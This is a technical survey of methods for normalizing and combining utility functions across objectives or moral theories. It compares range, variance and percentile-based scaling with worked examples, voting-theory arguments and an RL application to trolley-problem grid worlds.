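The range and the standard deviation have the same breakdown point, but the range is more sensitive to a single outlier. One huge value M in a sample of size n makes the range about M but the standard deviation only about M/√n. The breakdown point doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on whether the error is bounded, not on how fast it grows.

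In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) propose a finer measure, the share of the data that someone must change to move an estimate by a chosen amount. In the table's example, changing one value can double the range, while changing ten can widen the percentile gap from 90 to only about 91. Once someone changes slightly more than 50, however, they can widen the gap without limit.

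A high breakdown point is desirable when extreme values are mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point. But O in the running example is a real action with very high utility under objective B. A unit that is robust to up to 5% bad data will also be insensitive to real actions that make up less than 5% of the reference distribution, and the sample alone can't show whether an extreme value is a mistake or a real action.

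### The running example with 100 sampled actions

Suppose several people apply sampled-range scaling to the running example, and each draws 100 of the 1,000 actions without replacement. Each sample has a 10% chance of including O. Objective A's sampled range is about 98 whether or not the sample includes O. Objective B's is about 98 without O and about 10,000 with it.

In nine samples out of ten, the ratio r of B's unit to A's is therefore about 1, and in the tenth it is about 100. When r is about 1, Q beats P, and O wins if it is an option. When r is about 100, P wins whether or not O is an option. The people can therefore make different decisions because of one draw, even though they agree about the objectives, the weights and the method.

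A sample that misses O also removes the cap that range scaling puts on each objective's contribution. If O later turns up as an option, its scaled value under B is about 102 instead of 1, and it adds about 41 to the weighted sum instead of 0.4. Clipping, which replaces values beyond a limit with the limit, would restore the cap. With B's scaled values clipped at 1, O scores about 0.4 and loses to Q, which scores about 0.66.

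Averaging the unit over many samples does not solve the problem either. B's average sampled range is about 1,090, which makes r about 11. At that ratio, P beats Q, but O wins when all three are available. Almost no individual sample would produce both results.

A larger sample raises the chance of including O, but slowly. Reaching 95% takes 950 of the 1,000 actions, or 2,995 draws if the same action can come up more than once, so it would be easier to check the whole list.

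## Scaling by variance and other averages over actions

Range scaling takes its unit from two actions and ignores the rest. Other methods average over the whole action space, so every action affects the unit in proportion to its probability. Let a and b be actions drawn independently from the reference distribution, and let E stand for the average over such draws. The main candidates for the unit of an objective u are:

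- the standard deviation, √E[(u(a) − mean)²]
- the mean absolute difference, E|u(a) − u(b)|
- the mean absolute deviation from the median, E|u(a) − median|
- the max-mean gap, max u − mean

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed the first three in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Multiplying u by a positive number multiplies all four units by the same number, so the scaled objective does not depend on which numbers represent the preferences.

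Dividing by the standard deviation gives every objective a variance of 1, which is why it is called variance scaling. The standard deviation squares the gaps before averaging them, so large gaps affect it more than they affect the mean absolute difference. In the running example, action O raises objective B's mean absolute difference from 33 to 53 but its standard deviation from 29 to 316.

### Max-mean scaling and mirror images

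Armstrong preferred the max-mean gap because it measures how much an optimal policy improves on a random one. But the gap depends heavily on whether the objective's rare values are good or bad.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord show this with two kinds of theory. Under a Top-Heavy theory, most options are close to the best and a few are terrible. Under a Bottom-Heavy theory, most are close to the worst and a few are wonderful. Suppose there are 100 equally likely actions, and a Top-Heavy theory values 99 of them at 0 and one at −100. The mean is −1, so a random policy falls 1 point short of the best action on average. If a Bottom-Heavy theory values 99 actions at 0 and one at 100, a random policy falls 99 points short. After max-mean scaling, the gap between the best and worst actions is 100 units under the Top-Heavy theory and about 1 under the Bottom-Heavy one.

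The table gives this scaled gap for several methods. It also includes a Bipolar theory, under which 50 actions have value 0 and 50 have value 100, and an Outlier theory, under which 98 actions have value 0, one has value 100 and one has value −100.

| Theory | Range | Standard deviation | Mean absolute difference | Deviation from median | Max − mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-Heavy | 1 | 10 | 51 | 100 | 100 |
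| Bottom-Heavy | 1 | 10 | 51 | 100 | 1 |
| Bipolar | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Outlier | 1 | 14 | 51 | 100 | 2 |

The standard deviation, the mean absolute difference and the deviation from the median all treat mirror images alike. They also give the Bipolar theory a smaller range than the Outlier theory, as the Sophie case seemed to require. But how much smaller depends on the measure, and MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord had no clear intuition about which measure was right, so they looked for a more formal argument.

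### The principle of equal say

Their argument rests on the principle of equal say, which holds that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over the agent's decisions. The argument starts from neutrality, the idea that a rule for acting under moral uncertainty should not favour some theories over others. So whichever theory an agent is very confident in, the rule should not generally recommend actions that are very bad by that theory's standards.

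Some choices of unit violate this condition. If total and average utilitarianism share a unit in worlds with one person, total utilitarianism dominates, as in the earlier example. If they share a unit in worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism decides almost every real question about population size. To avoid both results, an agent needs units that give equally credible theories the same influence.

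The last step does not strictly follow. Neutrality rules out very lopsided units, but it still allows a theory to have twice the influence of an equally credible rival. Equal influence is the natural default if there is no reason to favour either theory.

One could also object that we owe fairness to people, not to theories, and that some theories have higher stakes than others. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply that it depends on what normalization is for. If it is meant to describe how the theories really compare, they disagree among themselves about whether equal say is relevant. But normalization could also deliberately depart from the true comparison to stop high-stakes theories from dominating, or provide a way to decide when no true comparison exists. They think equal say is clearly relevant to both of these purposes.

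Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, objects to giving theories equal say. He imagines an agent with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a self-styled religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski*, whose main teaching is to take it easy. Intuitively, this agent should devote far more of her resources to helping others than to bowling. But equal say gives Dudeism as much influence as Singer's view.

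Broad scaling allows stakes to vary between decisions. A lie can be minor for a utilitarian and serious for a Kantian, as long as the two theories have equal influence overall. This doesn't answer Baker's objection, because Dudeism seems to have low stakes everywhere. However, like Sepielli's complaint about Lockhart's principle, the objection assumes that the theories' units can be compared. If they can, the agent could use that comparison to set the scale.

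### Equal distance from a flat objective

One formal argument is geometric. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest flat objective, an approach that can also support range scaling.

With two actions, we can plot an objective as a point whose coordinates are its two values. The flat objectives form the diagonal. An objective at (−4, 1) is about 3.5 from the diagonal and one at (3, 4) is about 0.7 from it, so the first has five times as much influence. Dividing each objective by its distance gives them equal influence.

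With n equally likely actions, the nearest flat objective gives every action the mean value, and its distance from the original objective is √n times the original's standard deviation. Since √n is the same for every objective, objectives that are equally far from their nearest flat objective have equal variance.

This calculation uses ordinary straight-line distance, and other kinds give other units. If we add up the absolute gaps instead, the nearest flat objective is at the median, and equal distance means an equal mean absolute deviation from the median. If we count only the largest gap, we get range scaling. None of the infinitely many distances between these extremes supports max-mean scaling, because an objective and its negation are always equally far from the diagonal.

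Straight-line distance is the only distance in this family that treats all directions in the space alike. I don't find this a strong reason to prefer it. Each axis represents an action and a diagonal direction represents a mixture of actions, so it is unclear why the two should be interchangeable. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the choice a matter of mathematical taste and do not rest their conclusion on this argument alone.

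### Equal chance of influencing the decision

Their other argument comes from voting theory, which measures a voter's power by the chance of casting the decisive vote when nothing is known about the other votes. Suppose an agent has already combined some unknown theories into a total score for each action, and now gives a tiny credence p to a new theory T. Take two actions, a and b, where a scores d higher than b under T. Adding T can reverse the choice only if b was ahead by less than about p × d. If b's lead has a smooth probability distribution with density f near zero, the chance of a reversal is about f × p × d.

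The chance of being decisive is therefore proportional to d. Averaged over all pairs of actions, it is proportional to the mean absolute difference, so equalizing voting power means using that mean as the unit of utility.

This treats every reversal as equally important, although by utilitarian standards it matters far more to win a decision about a million lives than one about a pinprick. When T reverses the choice, the outcome improves by d according to T, so the expected improvement is f × p × d². The average squared difference between two random actions is twice the variance, so requiring equal expected improvement leads to variance scaling.

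Both versions assume ignorance about the other theories. The unknown scores must treat all actions symmetrically, a near-tie between any two actions must be possible, and the availability of one action must be independent of which others are available. The versions differ only in whether they count the size of the improvement. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord find counting it more natural. Variance is also the only unit that appears in both formal arguments, so they tentatively conclude that it is the best unit.

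The agreement between the two arguments gives variance less support than it seems to, because each argument leads to variance only if the differences are squared, which is optional. The voting argument also applies only to the first small amount of credence, so it doesn't guarantee that an objective with a weight of 40% will have 40% of the influence.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison* credits Cotton-Barratt with showing that variance scaling also discourages lying when whoever reports an objective does not know what the others will be. The calculation suggests this is because the chance of reversing a choice between two actions depends on the reported difference between them, while the benefit depends on the true difference. Among all reports with the same variance, the average product of the two differences is largest when the reported differences are proportional to the true ones. Under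 range scaling, the reporter would gain by reporting 1 for every action above the mean and 0 for every action below it.

### The running example

| Unit | Objective A | Objective B | Ratio r | Choice between P and Q | Choice among all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 28.9 | 316 | 10.9 | P | O |
| Mean absolute difference | 33 | 53 | 1.6 | P | O |
| Deviation from median | 25 | 35 | 1.4 | P | O |
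| Max − mean | 50 | 9,940 | 199 | P | P |
| Mean − min | 50 | 60 | 1.2 | Q | O |

Under variance scaling, P scores about 1.71, Q scores 1.53 and O scores 12.7. Action O accounts for about 99% of objective B's variance, which makes B's unit so large that B hardly affects the choice between P and Q. Q's lead under B adds only 0.025 to the weighted sum, while P's lead under A adds 0.21. When O is available, B alone determines the choice, so the objectives have equal influence only on average over decisions.

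Variance scaling limits how much a rare action can score. An action with probability q cannot be more than √((1 − q)/q) standard deviations from the mean, which is 31.6 for one action in a thousand. O is already 31.5 standard deviations above the mean, so making it even better under B would barely raise its scaled score. But this limit is higher than range scaling's limit of 1, so a single action can still outweigh the largest possible gain under objective A.

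### Infinite variance and changing credences

Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that the variance over all possible options is undefined for some theories without an upper or lower limit, such as total utilitarianism, so their utilities can't be divided by it. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid this by weighting each option by the agent's fundamental prior, the credence she would give it before any evidence.

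The variance is finite if extreme values are rare enough. For a Pareto distribution, this requires a tail index above 2. With an index of 1.5, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. The mean absolute difference and the deviation from the median need only a finite mean, so they work whenever the index is above 1.

Gustafsson finds it implausible that what an agent should do now depends on her past priors, and cites Pivato's complaint that the weighting is ad hoc. Using her current credences instead would make the scale shift whenever she learned something or made a decision.

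Gustafsson also argues against the narrow version, which sets a new scale for each decision. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories and is about to see evidence that will raise her credence in one of them to 60%. If the evidence favours the first theory, she will choose between an option worth 5 under that theory and 1 under the other, and an option worth 4 under both. If it favours the second theory, the values under the two theories are swapped.

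With only two options, narrow variance scaling follows the more credible theory, so she takes the 5-or-1 option either way. Conditional on either theory, this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always taking the other option is worth 4. Her plan is therefore worse according to both theories. Narrow range scaling has the same flaw. Using one scale for both possible decisions fixes the problem, but Gustafsson objects that her choice would then depend on options she can no longer reach.

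### Irrelevant details and duplicate actions

The irrelevant details that worry Armstrong, such as the colour of the ink on a document, can have large effects. Suppose an objective depends only on what the agent does in one possible world, where the ink may be any of 100 equally likely colours. If the agent can choose separately for each colour, the objective's standard deviation over policies is a tenth of what it would be if the agent ignored the colour. Dividing by this standard deviation gives the objective ten times as much influence relative to one that depends only on what the agent does in a different world.

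The problem comes from measuring the variance over complete policies. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to take the variance within each decision and average it over the decisions the agent might face. Splitting one decision into 100 equally likely copies leaves that average unchanged, so this objection doesn't apply to their definition.

It does not solve the problem of duplicate actions within a decision. Gustafsson explains that splitting an action into two versions is harmless if they share the original's probability, but adding a separate duplicate raises the total. A second copy of O would raise objective B's standard deviation from 316 to about 445, even though the agent gains no new option.

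### Compromises that leave someone worse off

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers agents who cannot communicate but could all benefit by giving some weight to each other's goals. An agent has no reason to take part if it expects to lose by doing so. Treutlein shows that variance scaling can produce such a loss in a game where two players each choose one of two actions:

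| Player 1's action | Player 2's action | Player 1's utility | Player 2's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | a₂ | 0 | 0 |
| a₁ | b₂ | −3 | −1 |
| b₁ | a₂ | −1 | 3 |
| b₁ | b₂ | −4 | 2 |

If the players pursue their own goals, they choose a₁ and a₂ and both get 0. Their utilities have the same variance over the four outcomes, so scaling by variance does not change their relative size. The sum of their utilities is largest when they choose b₁ and a₂, which leaves player 1 with −1.

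Treutlein suspected that other normalization methods have the same problem, and this example confirms it for many of them. Player 2's four utilities are player 1's plus 3, so the two players have the same range, mean difference, max-mean gap and percentile gaps. Normalizing by any of these therefore selects the same outcome.

Treutlein prefers to choose the outcome first, using the Nash bargaining solution, which never leaves anyone below the disagreement point. That outcome still maximizes some weighted sum of the utilities, but the weights are determined by the bargaining solution. The objection matters most when the parties can refuse a deal, and less when one person is combining moral theories, because theories are not agents that can refuse.

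### Estimating the variance by sampling

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord respond to the complaint that broad scaling is hard to apply by saying that they are offering a criterion of what is right, which is separate from a practical decision procedure. But anyone who wants to program the method needs a procedure. The commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* who wanted a method that is easy to carry out by sampling thought variance was probably the best choice. Another comment proposed sampling the favourite policy of a randomly chosen theory instead of a uniformly random policy.

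Range scaling requires solving two optimization problems for each objective and max-mean scaling requires solving one, but estimating a variance requires none. With 1,000 draws from a normal distribution, the estimated standard deviation is typically within about 2% of the true value.

Rare extremes make the estimate much less reliable. In the running example, nine out of ten samples of 100 actions miss O and give a standard deviation of about 29 for objective B. The samples that include O give about 1,000. People with different samples would disagree about P and Q, although all of them would choose O if it were available. Unlike the range, the variance estimate is correct on average, so pooling the estimates from many samples eventually gives the correct unit.

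### Variance voting in reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) adapted variance scaling to agents that make a series of decisions. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize a reward. Ecoffet and Lehman gave their program a reward function for each moral theory and a credence in each theory. They then had to decide which variance to equalize.

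They used the variance of Q-values. For a theory i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect under that theory if it takes action a in state s and then follows its compromise policy. Ecoffet and Lehman compute the variance of these values across the actions available in each state, and average it over the states the agent visits. The square root of that average is the theory's unit, σᵢ. In every state, the agent takes the action with the highest total of

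credence in i × (Qᵢ(s, a) − the mean of Qᵢ in state s) / σᵢ

over all the theories. Because σᵢ is an average over states, a theory has more influence in states where it has more at stake.

Q-learning, a common learning method, estimates each theory's values as if that theory would control every later action. Ecoffet and Lehman's algorithm, Variance-SARSA, instead uses the action that the compromise policy actually takes next. The difference affected the agent's behavior in a test where it had to lie to a guard before it could push a man in front of a runaway trolley. With Q-learning, the agent often lied and then did not push, which was no better than doing nothing under utilitarianism and worse under deontology.

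All the tests were small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. Under utilitarianism, everyone harmed counted, while under deontology, only the people harmed by the agent's own intervention did. In the classic version, the agent could redirect a trolley from X people to one bystander, with X between 1 and 10. Under variance voting, the agent redirected the trolley more readily as X grew.

Ecoffet and Lehman compared variance voting with Nash voting, in which each theory has the same budget of votes and spends it strategically. In the classic version, Nash voting followed the more credible theory regardless of X. In another version, the agent could push a man onto the track, redirect the trolley towards two people or do nothing. Variance voting chose the compromise of redirecting the trolley when the credences were similar, but Nash voting never did, apart from minor artifacts. Each result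 comes from a single training run with two theories and hand-written rewards, so the tests mainly confirm that the algorithm follows its formula.

Ecoffet and Lehman also found a serious failure of variance scaling when they added a "doomsday" action worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The agent never took this action, but in many cases adding it changed the decision from redirecting the trolley to doing nothing. The new action increased utilitarianism's variance far more than deontology's, so utilitarianism's preference between the other two actions counted for less.

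The size of the effect can be illustrated by simplifying the problem to a single choice, with X spread evenly from 1 to 10. Without the doomsday action, the agent redirects the trolley from ten people if its credence in utilitarianism is above 37%. Adding the doomsday action raises this threshold to 78%.

Deleting any action that every theory rejects would solve this case. But as Ecoffet and Lehman note, even a tiny credence in a third theory that favoured doomsday would bring the action back. They suggest that the variance might include only actions the agent's policy takes, but did not test this.

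Variance-SARSA can also fail to settle on a policy. Ecoffet and Lehman give an example in which two equally credible theories prefer different first actions, and each theory's preferred action leads to a state where that theory has more at stake. Following one theory therefore increases its variance and reduces its influence, so the agent switches to the other theory's preferred action, and it keeps switching back and forth forever. The problem did not arise in their experiments. Choosing between the two actions at random would be stable, and they outline an algorithm that might learn to do so.

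## Percentile spreads and percentile ranks

Unlike the range and the standard deviation, an objective's 5th and 95th percentiles barely depend on any single action. Objective B's percentiles would stay the same if action O were worth 10 million instead of 10,000. There are three easily confused ways to build a scale from percentiles. Let q₅ and q₉₅ be the 5th and 95th percentiles of an objective u, and let b be a random action from the reference distribution.

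| Method | Score of action a | Positive affine transformation? |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile-spread scaling | u(a) / (q₉₅ − q₅) | Yes |
| Percentile-spread scaling with clipping | (u(a) − q₅) / (q₉₅ − q₅), but never below 0 or above 1 | No |
| Percentile rank | P(u(b) ≤ u(a)) | No |

Subtracting q₅ matters only with clipping, where it determines which utilities the limits fall on.

*Standardization*, a data-analysis tutorial, treats dividing by the gap between two percentiles as a general form of range scaling and uses the 25th and 75th percentiles as its example. With the 0th and 100th percentiles, the method is the same as range scaling. DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning program, uses the 5th and 95th.

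### Distances and ranks

In *How to standardize (if you must)*, D'Agostino, Dardanoni and Ghiselli Ricci (2017) consider how to compare values from different groups, such as publication counts in mathematics and physics. They require that, within a group, larger gaps between values remain larger after scaling. They prove that, under this and a few other conditions, a method based on standard summary statistics can only subtract one number and divide by another. Range, variance and percentile-spread scaling all have this form. Percentile ranks violate the requirement because neighbouring values are always one rank apart, however far apart the original values are.

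Their example has two groups of 100 values. In one group, ten values are 6, one is 5 and the rest are 2. In the other, nine are 6, one is 3 and the rest are 2. The 3 ranks higher because it comes tenth in its group, while the 5 comes eleventh. But the 5 is close in value to the top of its group, and the 3 is close to the bottom of its own. The 5 is 2.09 standard deviations above its group's mean, compared with 0.55 for the 3. Percentile-spread scaling also places the 5 higher. The 5th and 95th percentiles are 4 apart in both groups, and the 5 is three-quarters of the way between them, compared with one-quarter for the 3.

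The 25th and 75th percentiles would not work here because both equal 2 in each group, which makes the gap between them zero. The 5th and 95th percentiles also fail for the Top-Heavy, Bottom-Heavy and Outlier theories in the earlier comparison. Each of those theories assigns the same value to at least 98 of its 100 actions, so it has no percentile spread to divide by, even though it assigns the remaining actions very high or very low values. A designer could set a minimum divisor, but it would be in the objective's original units, which are arbitrary.

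Percentile rank always produces a score. If an objective has no ties, its ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever its original distribution. All such objectives therefore have the same range, variance and mean absolute difference after the transformation. They have equal influence by every measure in the previous section, but only because the transformation discards the differences between their original distributions.

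### How clipping and ranks change preferences over gambles

Suppose an agent guided only by objective B must choose between a sure 100 and a gamble with a 2% chance of O and a 98% chance of an action worth 0.

| Measure | Gamble | Sure 100 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original utility | 200 | 100 | Gamble |
| Percentile-spread scaling | 2.2 | 1.1 | Gamble |
| Percentile-spread scaling with clipping | 0.02 | 1 | Sure 100 |
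| Percentile rank | 0.021 | 0.999 | Sure 100 |

Percentile-spread scaling divides both expected utilities by the same number, so it cannot change the preference, but clipping and ranks reverse it. Under B's utilities, the gamble is better whenever the chance of O is above 1%, while under the ranks that chance would have to be above about 99.9%.

With clipping, even getting O for certain only ties with the sure 100, because both score 1. Clipping treats all actions above the 95th percentile as equally good and all those below the 5th as equally bad. Percentile rank keeps these actions in order but shrinks the gap between O and the next-best action to 0.001.

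Ranks distort gambles when the reference distribution is denser in some places than in others. Objective A's values are evenly spaced, so its ranks are a positive affine transformation of its utilities and do not distort gambles.

For a normally distributed objective, an even gamble between 1 and 3 standard deviations above the mean has an average rank of 0.92. A sure 1.5 has a rank of 0.93, so it beats the gamble, even though the gamble's average utility is 2. Below the mean, the bias is toward the gamble. An even gamble between −1 and −3 has an average rank of 0.08 and beats a sure −1.5, which has a rank of 0.07.

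These reversals occur because the method transforms each outcome before averaging. Calculating each gamble's expected utility first and then finding its rank would never reverse an objective's preference, but it could turn a preference into a tie. In the example from objective B, the gamble and the sure 100 would both rank at 0.999, because no action in the reference distribution has a value between 100 and 200.

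### Expected rank as a chance of winning

A policy's expected percentile rank equals the probability that it does at least as well as a random reference action. To see this, let a be an action drawn from the policy and b an independent action from the reference distribution. If we fix a, its rank is by definition the probability that u(b) ≤ u(a). Averaging over the policy's possible actions gives

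E[rank of a] = Σ P(policy chooses a) × P(u(b) ≤ u(a)) = P(u(b) ≤ u(a) when both are random)

For example, the gamble on O yields O 2% of the time, and O beats or equals every reference action. Otherwise it yields 0, which equals the worst reference action and so succeeds one time in a thousand. Its total chance of success is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.021.

A weighted sum of ranks can also be read as a probability. Suppose we draw a random action, then pick objective A with probability 0.6 or objective B with probability 0.4. Action Q's weighted rank of 0.66 is the probability that Q does at least as well as the random action under the chosen objective.

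The identity applies only to comparisons with the reference distribution. Suppose one policy always picks an action of rank 0.6, while another picks an action of rank 0.5 with probability 60% and rank 1 otherwise. The second policy has the higher expected rank, 0.7, but it loses to the first in 60% of direct comparisons.

Estimating these probabilities does not require numerical utilities. Someone who can only judge which of two results is better can compare a policy's actions with random reference actions and count how often the policy's result is better. This is useful when training language models on human preferences.

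### Ties and the Borda Rule

The treatment of ties can greatly change a theory's influence. Suppose an absolutist theory forbids 1% of actions and regards all the others as equally acceptable. If an action's rank counts ties as wins, forbidden actions have rank 0.01 and permitted ones have rank 1, a difference of 0.99. If it counts only strict wins, the ranks are 0 and 0.01, a difference of 0.01. The theory therefore has 99 times as much influence under the first convention as under the second.

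The usual compromise is to count a tie as half a win, which gives the mid-rank:

mid-rank of a = P(u(b) < u(a)) + ½ P(u(b) = u(a))

The absolutist theory's mid-ranks are 0.005 and 0.505, a difference of 0.5. Its negation ranks the forbidden actions above the others, and its mid-ranks also differ by 0.5. A policy's expected mid-rank is its win rate against the reference distribution, counting each tie as half a win. The reference distribution scores exactly ½ against itself, because two independent draws from it are equally likely to win.

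Mid-ranks are a rescaled form of the Borda scores used in voting theory. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord define an option's Borda score as the number of options below it minus the number above it. They chose this way of handling ties so that every theory's scores have the same total, since a theory could otherwise gain voting power arbitrarily. With N equally likely options, the mid-rank is ½ + (Borda score)/(2N), so the same option has the highest credence-weighted sum on either measure.

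They recommend the Borda Rule for moral theories that only rank options. One of their arguments is that greater confidence in a theory should not make the recommended option worse by that theory's standards. A weighted sum of ranks meets this condition, because if X already beats Y, adding weight to a theory that prefers X cannot put Y ahead. Voting rules that always choose the option that wins every head-to-head contest, if one exists, do not meet it.

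However, they reject the Borda Rule for theories that also determine how large the differences between options are. For example, ranks can seriously distort a Bipolar theory. If half the actions are close to one of its two levels of value and half are close to the other, trivial differences among the permitted actions take up half of the rank scale.

In the interview *Will MacAskill on Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill describes a version of the rule that weights each option by a measure of how much of the space of possibilities it covers, instead of simply counting options. For example, drinking tea tomorrow covers more than drinking tea with one's left hand at 3 p.m. tomorrow. An option's score is the total measure of the options below it, which, apart from ties, is its percentile rank under a reference distribution.

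### Utility as the chance of beating a target

Decisions can also be turned into attempts to win without percentile rank. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995) show in *Expected Utility without Utility* that every agent who maximizes expected utility can be described as trying to win, if its utilities are bounded.

They first rescale the utility function U to run from 0 to 1. Since U rises from 0 to 1 as outcomes get better, it has the same mathematical form as a cumulative probability. There is therefore some random benchmark V for which U(x) is the probability that V is no better than x. If X is the uncertain result of a decision and is independent of V, then

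E[U(X)] = Σ P(X = x) × P(V is no better than x) = P(X is at least as good as V)

The same calculation links ranks to win rates, but here the target comes from the agent's own preferences instead of a list of actions. For example, under range scaling, objective B gives 100 a utility of 0.01. A sure 100 meets B's target only 1% of the time, because the target is O the other 99% of the time. The gamble with a 2% chance of O meets it 2% of the time, so the gamble scores higher under B. Percentile rank replaces this target with a random reference action, which is O only once in a thousand draws. The equivalence between expected utility and a chance of winning therefore doesn't support percentile rank, since the two methods generally use different targets.

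Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest several interpretations of the benchmark. It could be what the agent would get by walking away from the decision, an uncertain minimum that the agent needs to reach, or a result that would be fair to expect. They find none of these completely convincing.

Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, extend the result to Leonard Savage's theory, in which the probabilities are the agent's own judgments. They argue that targets are easier to explain because people need to understand only probabilities, not numerical utilities. Targets also account for attitudes to risk. If the target is most likely to be near the status quo, the agent is cautious about gains and takes risks to avoid losses, a pattern that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in people. The ranks of a normally distributed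 objective produce the same pattern around its mean.

The target must be independent of the result. Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of an investor whose target depends on inflation, so the same return may be good enough when inflation is low but not when it is high. Maximizing the chance of success is then not equivalent to maximizing the expected value of a single utility function.

Dependence can also make a policy look better than it is. Suppose one roll of a die determines both results. The reference action yields the number rolled, and the policy yields one more, or 1 after a six. The policy wins five times out of six, even though both produce each number equally often. With separate rolls, its win rate would be one half.

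### Optimization power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, used a logarithmic version of percentile rank to measure how successfully a process steers the world towards outcomes it ranks highly. The measure starts from the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved:

optimization power = −log₂ P(a random outcome is at least as good)

If a process achieves the second best of eight equally likely outcomes, two of the eight are at least as good, a share of ¼, so the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, and each further bit halves the share. Yudkowsky used logarithms because the probabilities can be extremely small, such as the chance that randomly rearranging the letters in a book would produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

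The measure requires only a preference ordering, so it ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Under objective B, O scores about 10 bits and the next-best action about 9, despite the difference of 9,900 points between them.

Alex Altair (2012), in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, objected to this loss of information. Suppose two processes achieve outcomes with the same utility and percentile rank, but one could have achieved something far better. That process seems less impressive because it missed so much. It would seem more impressive if it had instead avoided far worse outcomes. The number of bits is the same in every case. A commenter suggested measuring the gain over the average option in standard deviations, which amounts to variance scaling.

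*Optimisation Measures* (2023) gives a case in which bits and expected utility disagree. Three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. A sure 3 has higher expected utility than an even gamble between 0 and 4, which averages 2. But the sure 3 scores 0.58 bits, while the gamble averages 0.79. Plain percentile ranks would tie the two at ⅔. The gamble scores higher in bits because the logarithm gives more weight to steps near the top of the ranking.

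The same post also attempts to bring utility differences back. It measures every utility from the worst outcome and computes the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This measure again depends on an exact extreme. Adding a terrible enough outcome, even one with no chance of occurring, brings the share close to the default probability of doing at least as well. The score is then close to the ordinary number of bits, and the utility differences hardly matter.

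A theorem in the post explains why a compromise is difficult. It considers six requirements for a measure of optimization:

- It changes continuously.
- Multiplying the utilities by a positive number has no effect.
- Adding a constant to the utilities has no effect.
- It is zero when expected utility stays at its default level.
- It increases with expected utility.
- A gamble's score is the average of its outcomes' scores.

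Any measure that meets all six requirements is the expected value of a rescaled utility function. Scott Garrabrant's proposal gives up the last requirement. It measures an improvement in expected utility by the smallest change to the default probabilities that would achieve at least as much.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that an ordering alone cannot compare uncertain results. For instance, it cannot determine whether getting the second-best state for certain is better than an even chance of the best or the third best. Converting ranks to bits settles such questions, but only by giving every state a numerical value. An agent that maximizes expected bits is therefore still maximizing the expected value of a function, though not its original utility function.

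### The running example

The gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles is about 90 for both objectives, so r, the ratio of B's unit to A's, is about 1.

| Method | P | Q | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile-spread scaling | 0.71 | 0.73 | 44.4 |
| Percentile-spread scaling with clipping | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Percentile rank | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

Q beats P under all three methods, because O no longer inflates objective B's unit. When O is available, percentile-spread scaling chooses it by a huge margin. This method makes the middle 90% of actions span one unit but does not limit how far outside that interval an action can score.

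Clipping and ranks both cap B's contribution at 0.4, so Q wins. With clipping, the result depends on the upper limit. A limit of 2 instead of 1 would give O a score of 0.8 and make it the winner. Neither method distinguishes an O worth 10,000 from one worth 101.

Scaling by bits gives different results. P scores 1.69, Q scores 1.57 and O scores 3.99, because the logarithm gives weight to P's high rank under A and O's exceptional rank under B.

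No pair of units makes Q win both versions of the choice, because Q beats P only if r is below 4/3, and O beats both whenever r is below 83. A method that chooses Q both times must therefore do more than change the units, and every such method here alters some preferences over gambles. The table lists each method's choices, with samples of 100 actions for sampled-range scaling.

| Method | Choice between P and Q | Choice among all three | Keeps each objective's preferences over gambles |
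|---|---|---|---|
| Range | P | P | Yes |
| Sampled range, if the sample misses O | Q | O | Yes |
| Sampled range, if the sample includes O | P | P | Yes |
| Sampled range with clipping, if the sample misses O | Q | Q | No |
| Standard deviation | P | O | Yes |
| Mean absolute difference | P | O | Yes |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | P | O | Yes |
| Max − mean | P | P | Yes |
| Mean − min | Q | O | Yes |
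| Percentile spread | Q | O | Yes |
| Percentile spread with clipping | Q | Q | No |
| Percentile rank | Q | Q | No |
| Optimization power in bits | P | O | No |

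## Which actions are sampled, and with what probability

Most results in the running example depend on the assumption that the 1,000 actions are equally likely. Standard deviations, mean differences, percentiles and percentile ranks all depend on how common each value is, so calculating them requires a probability for every action. Exact range scaling requires only a list of the possible actions, because the best and worst actions set its unit however improbable they are. Sampled-range scaling also requires probabilities, because they determine how likely each action is to appear in the sample.

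### What counts as a random action

Armstrong had long favoured max-mean scaling, which compares the best policy with a random one, but in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019) he pointed out that "a random policy" is not well defined.

Suppose an agent acts by typing. One command is a single character, another is slightly longer, and any other text does nothing. If random typing produces the shorter command twice as often as the longer one, it isn't clear that its result should count twice as much. We could instead sample the three outcomes with equal probability, but then doing nothing would be sampled only a third of the time, even though almost all text does nothing.

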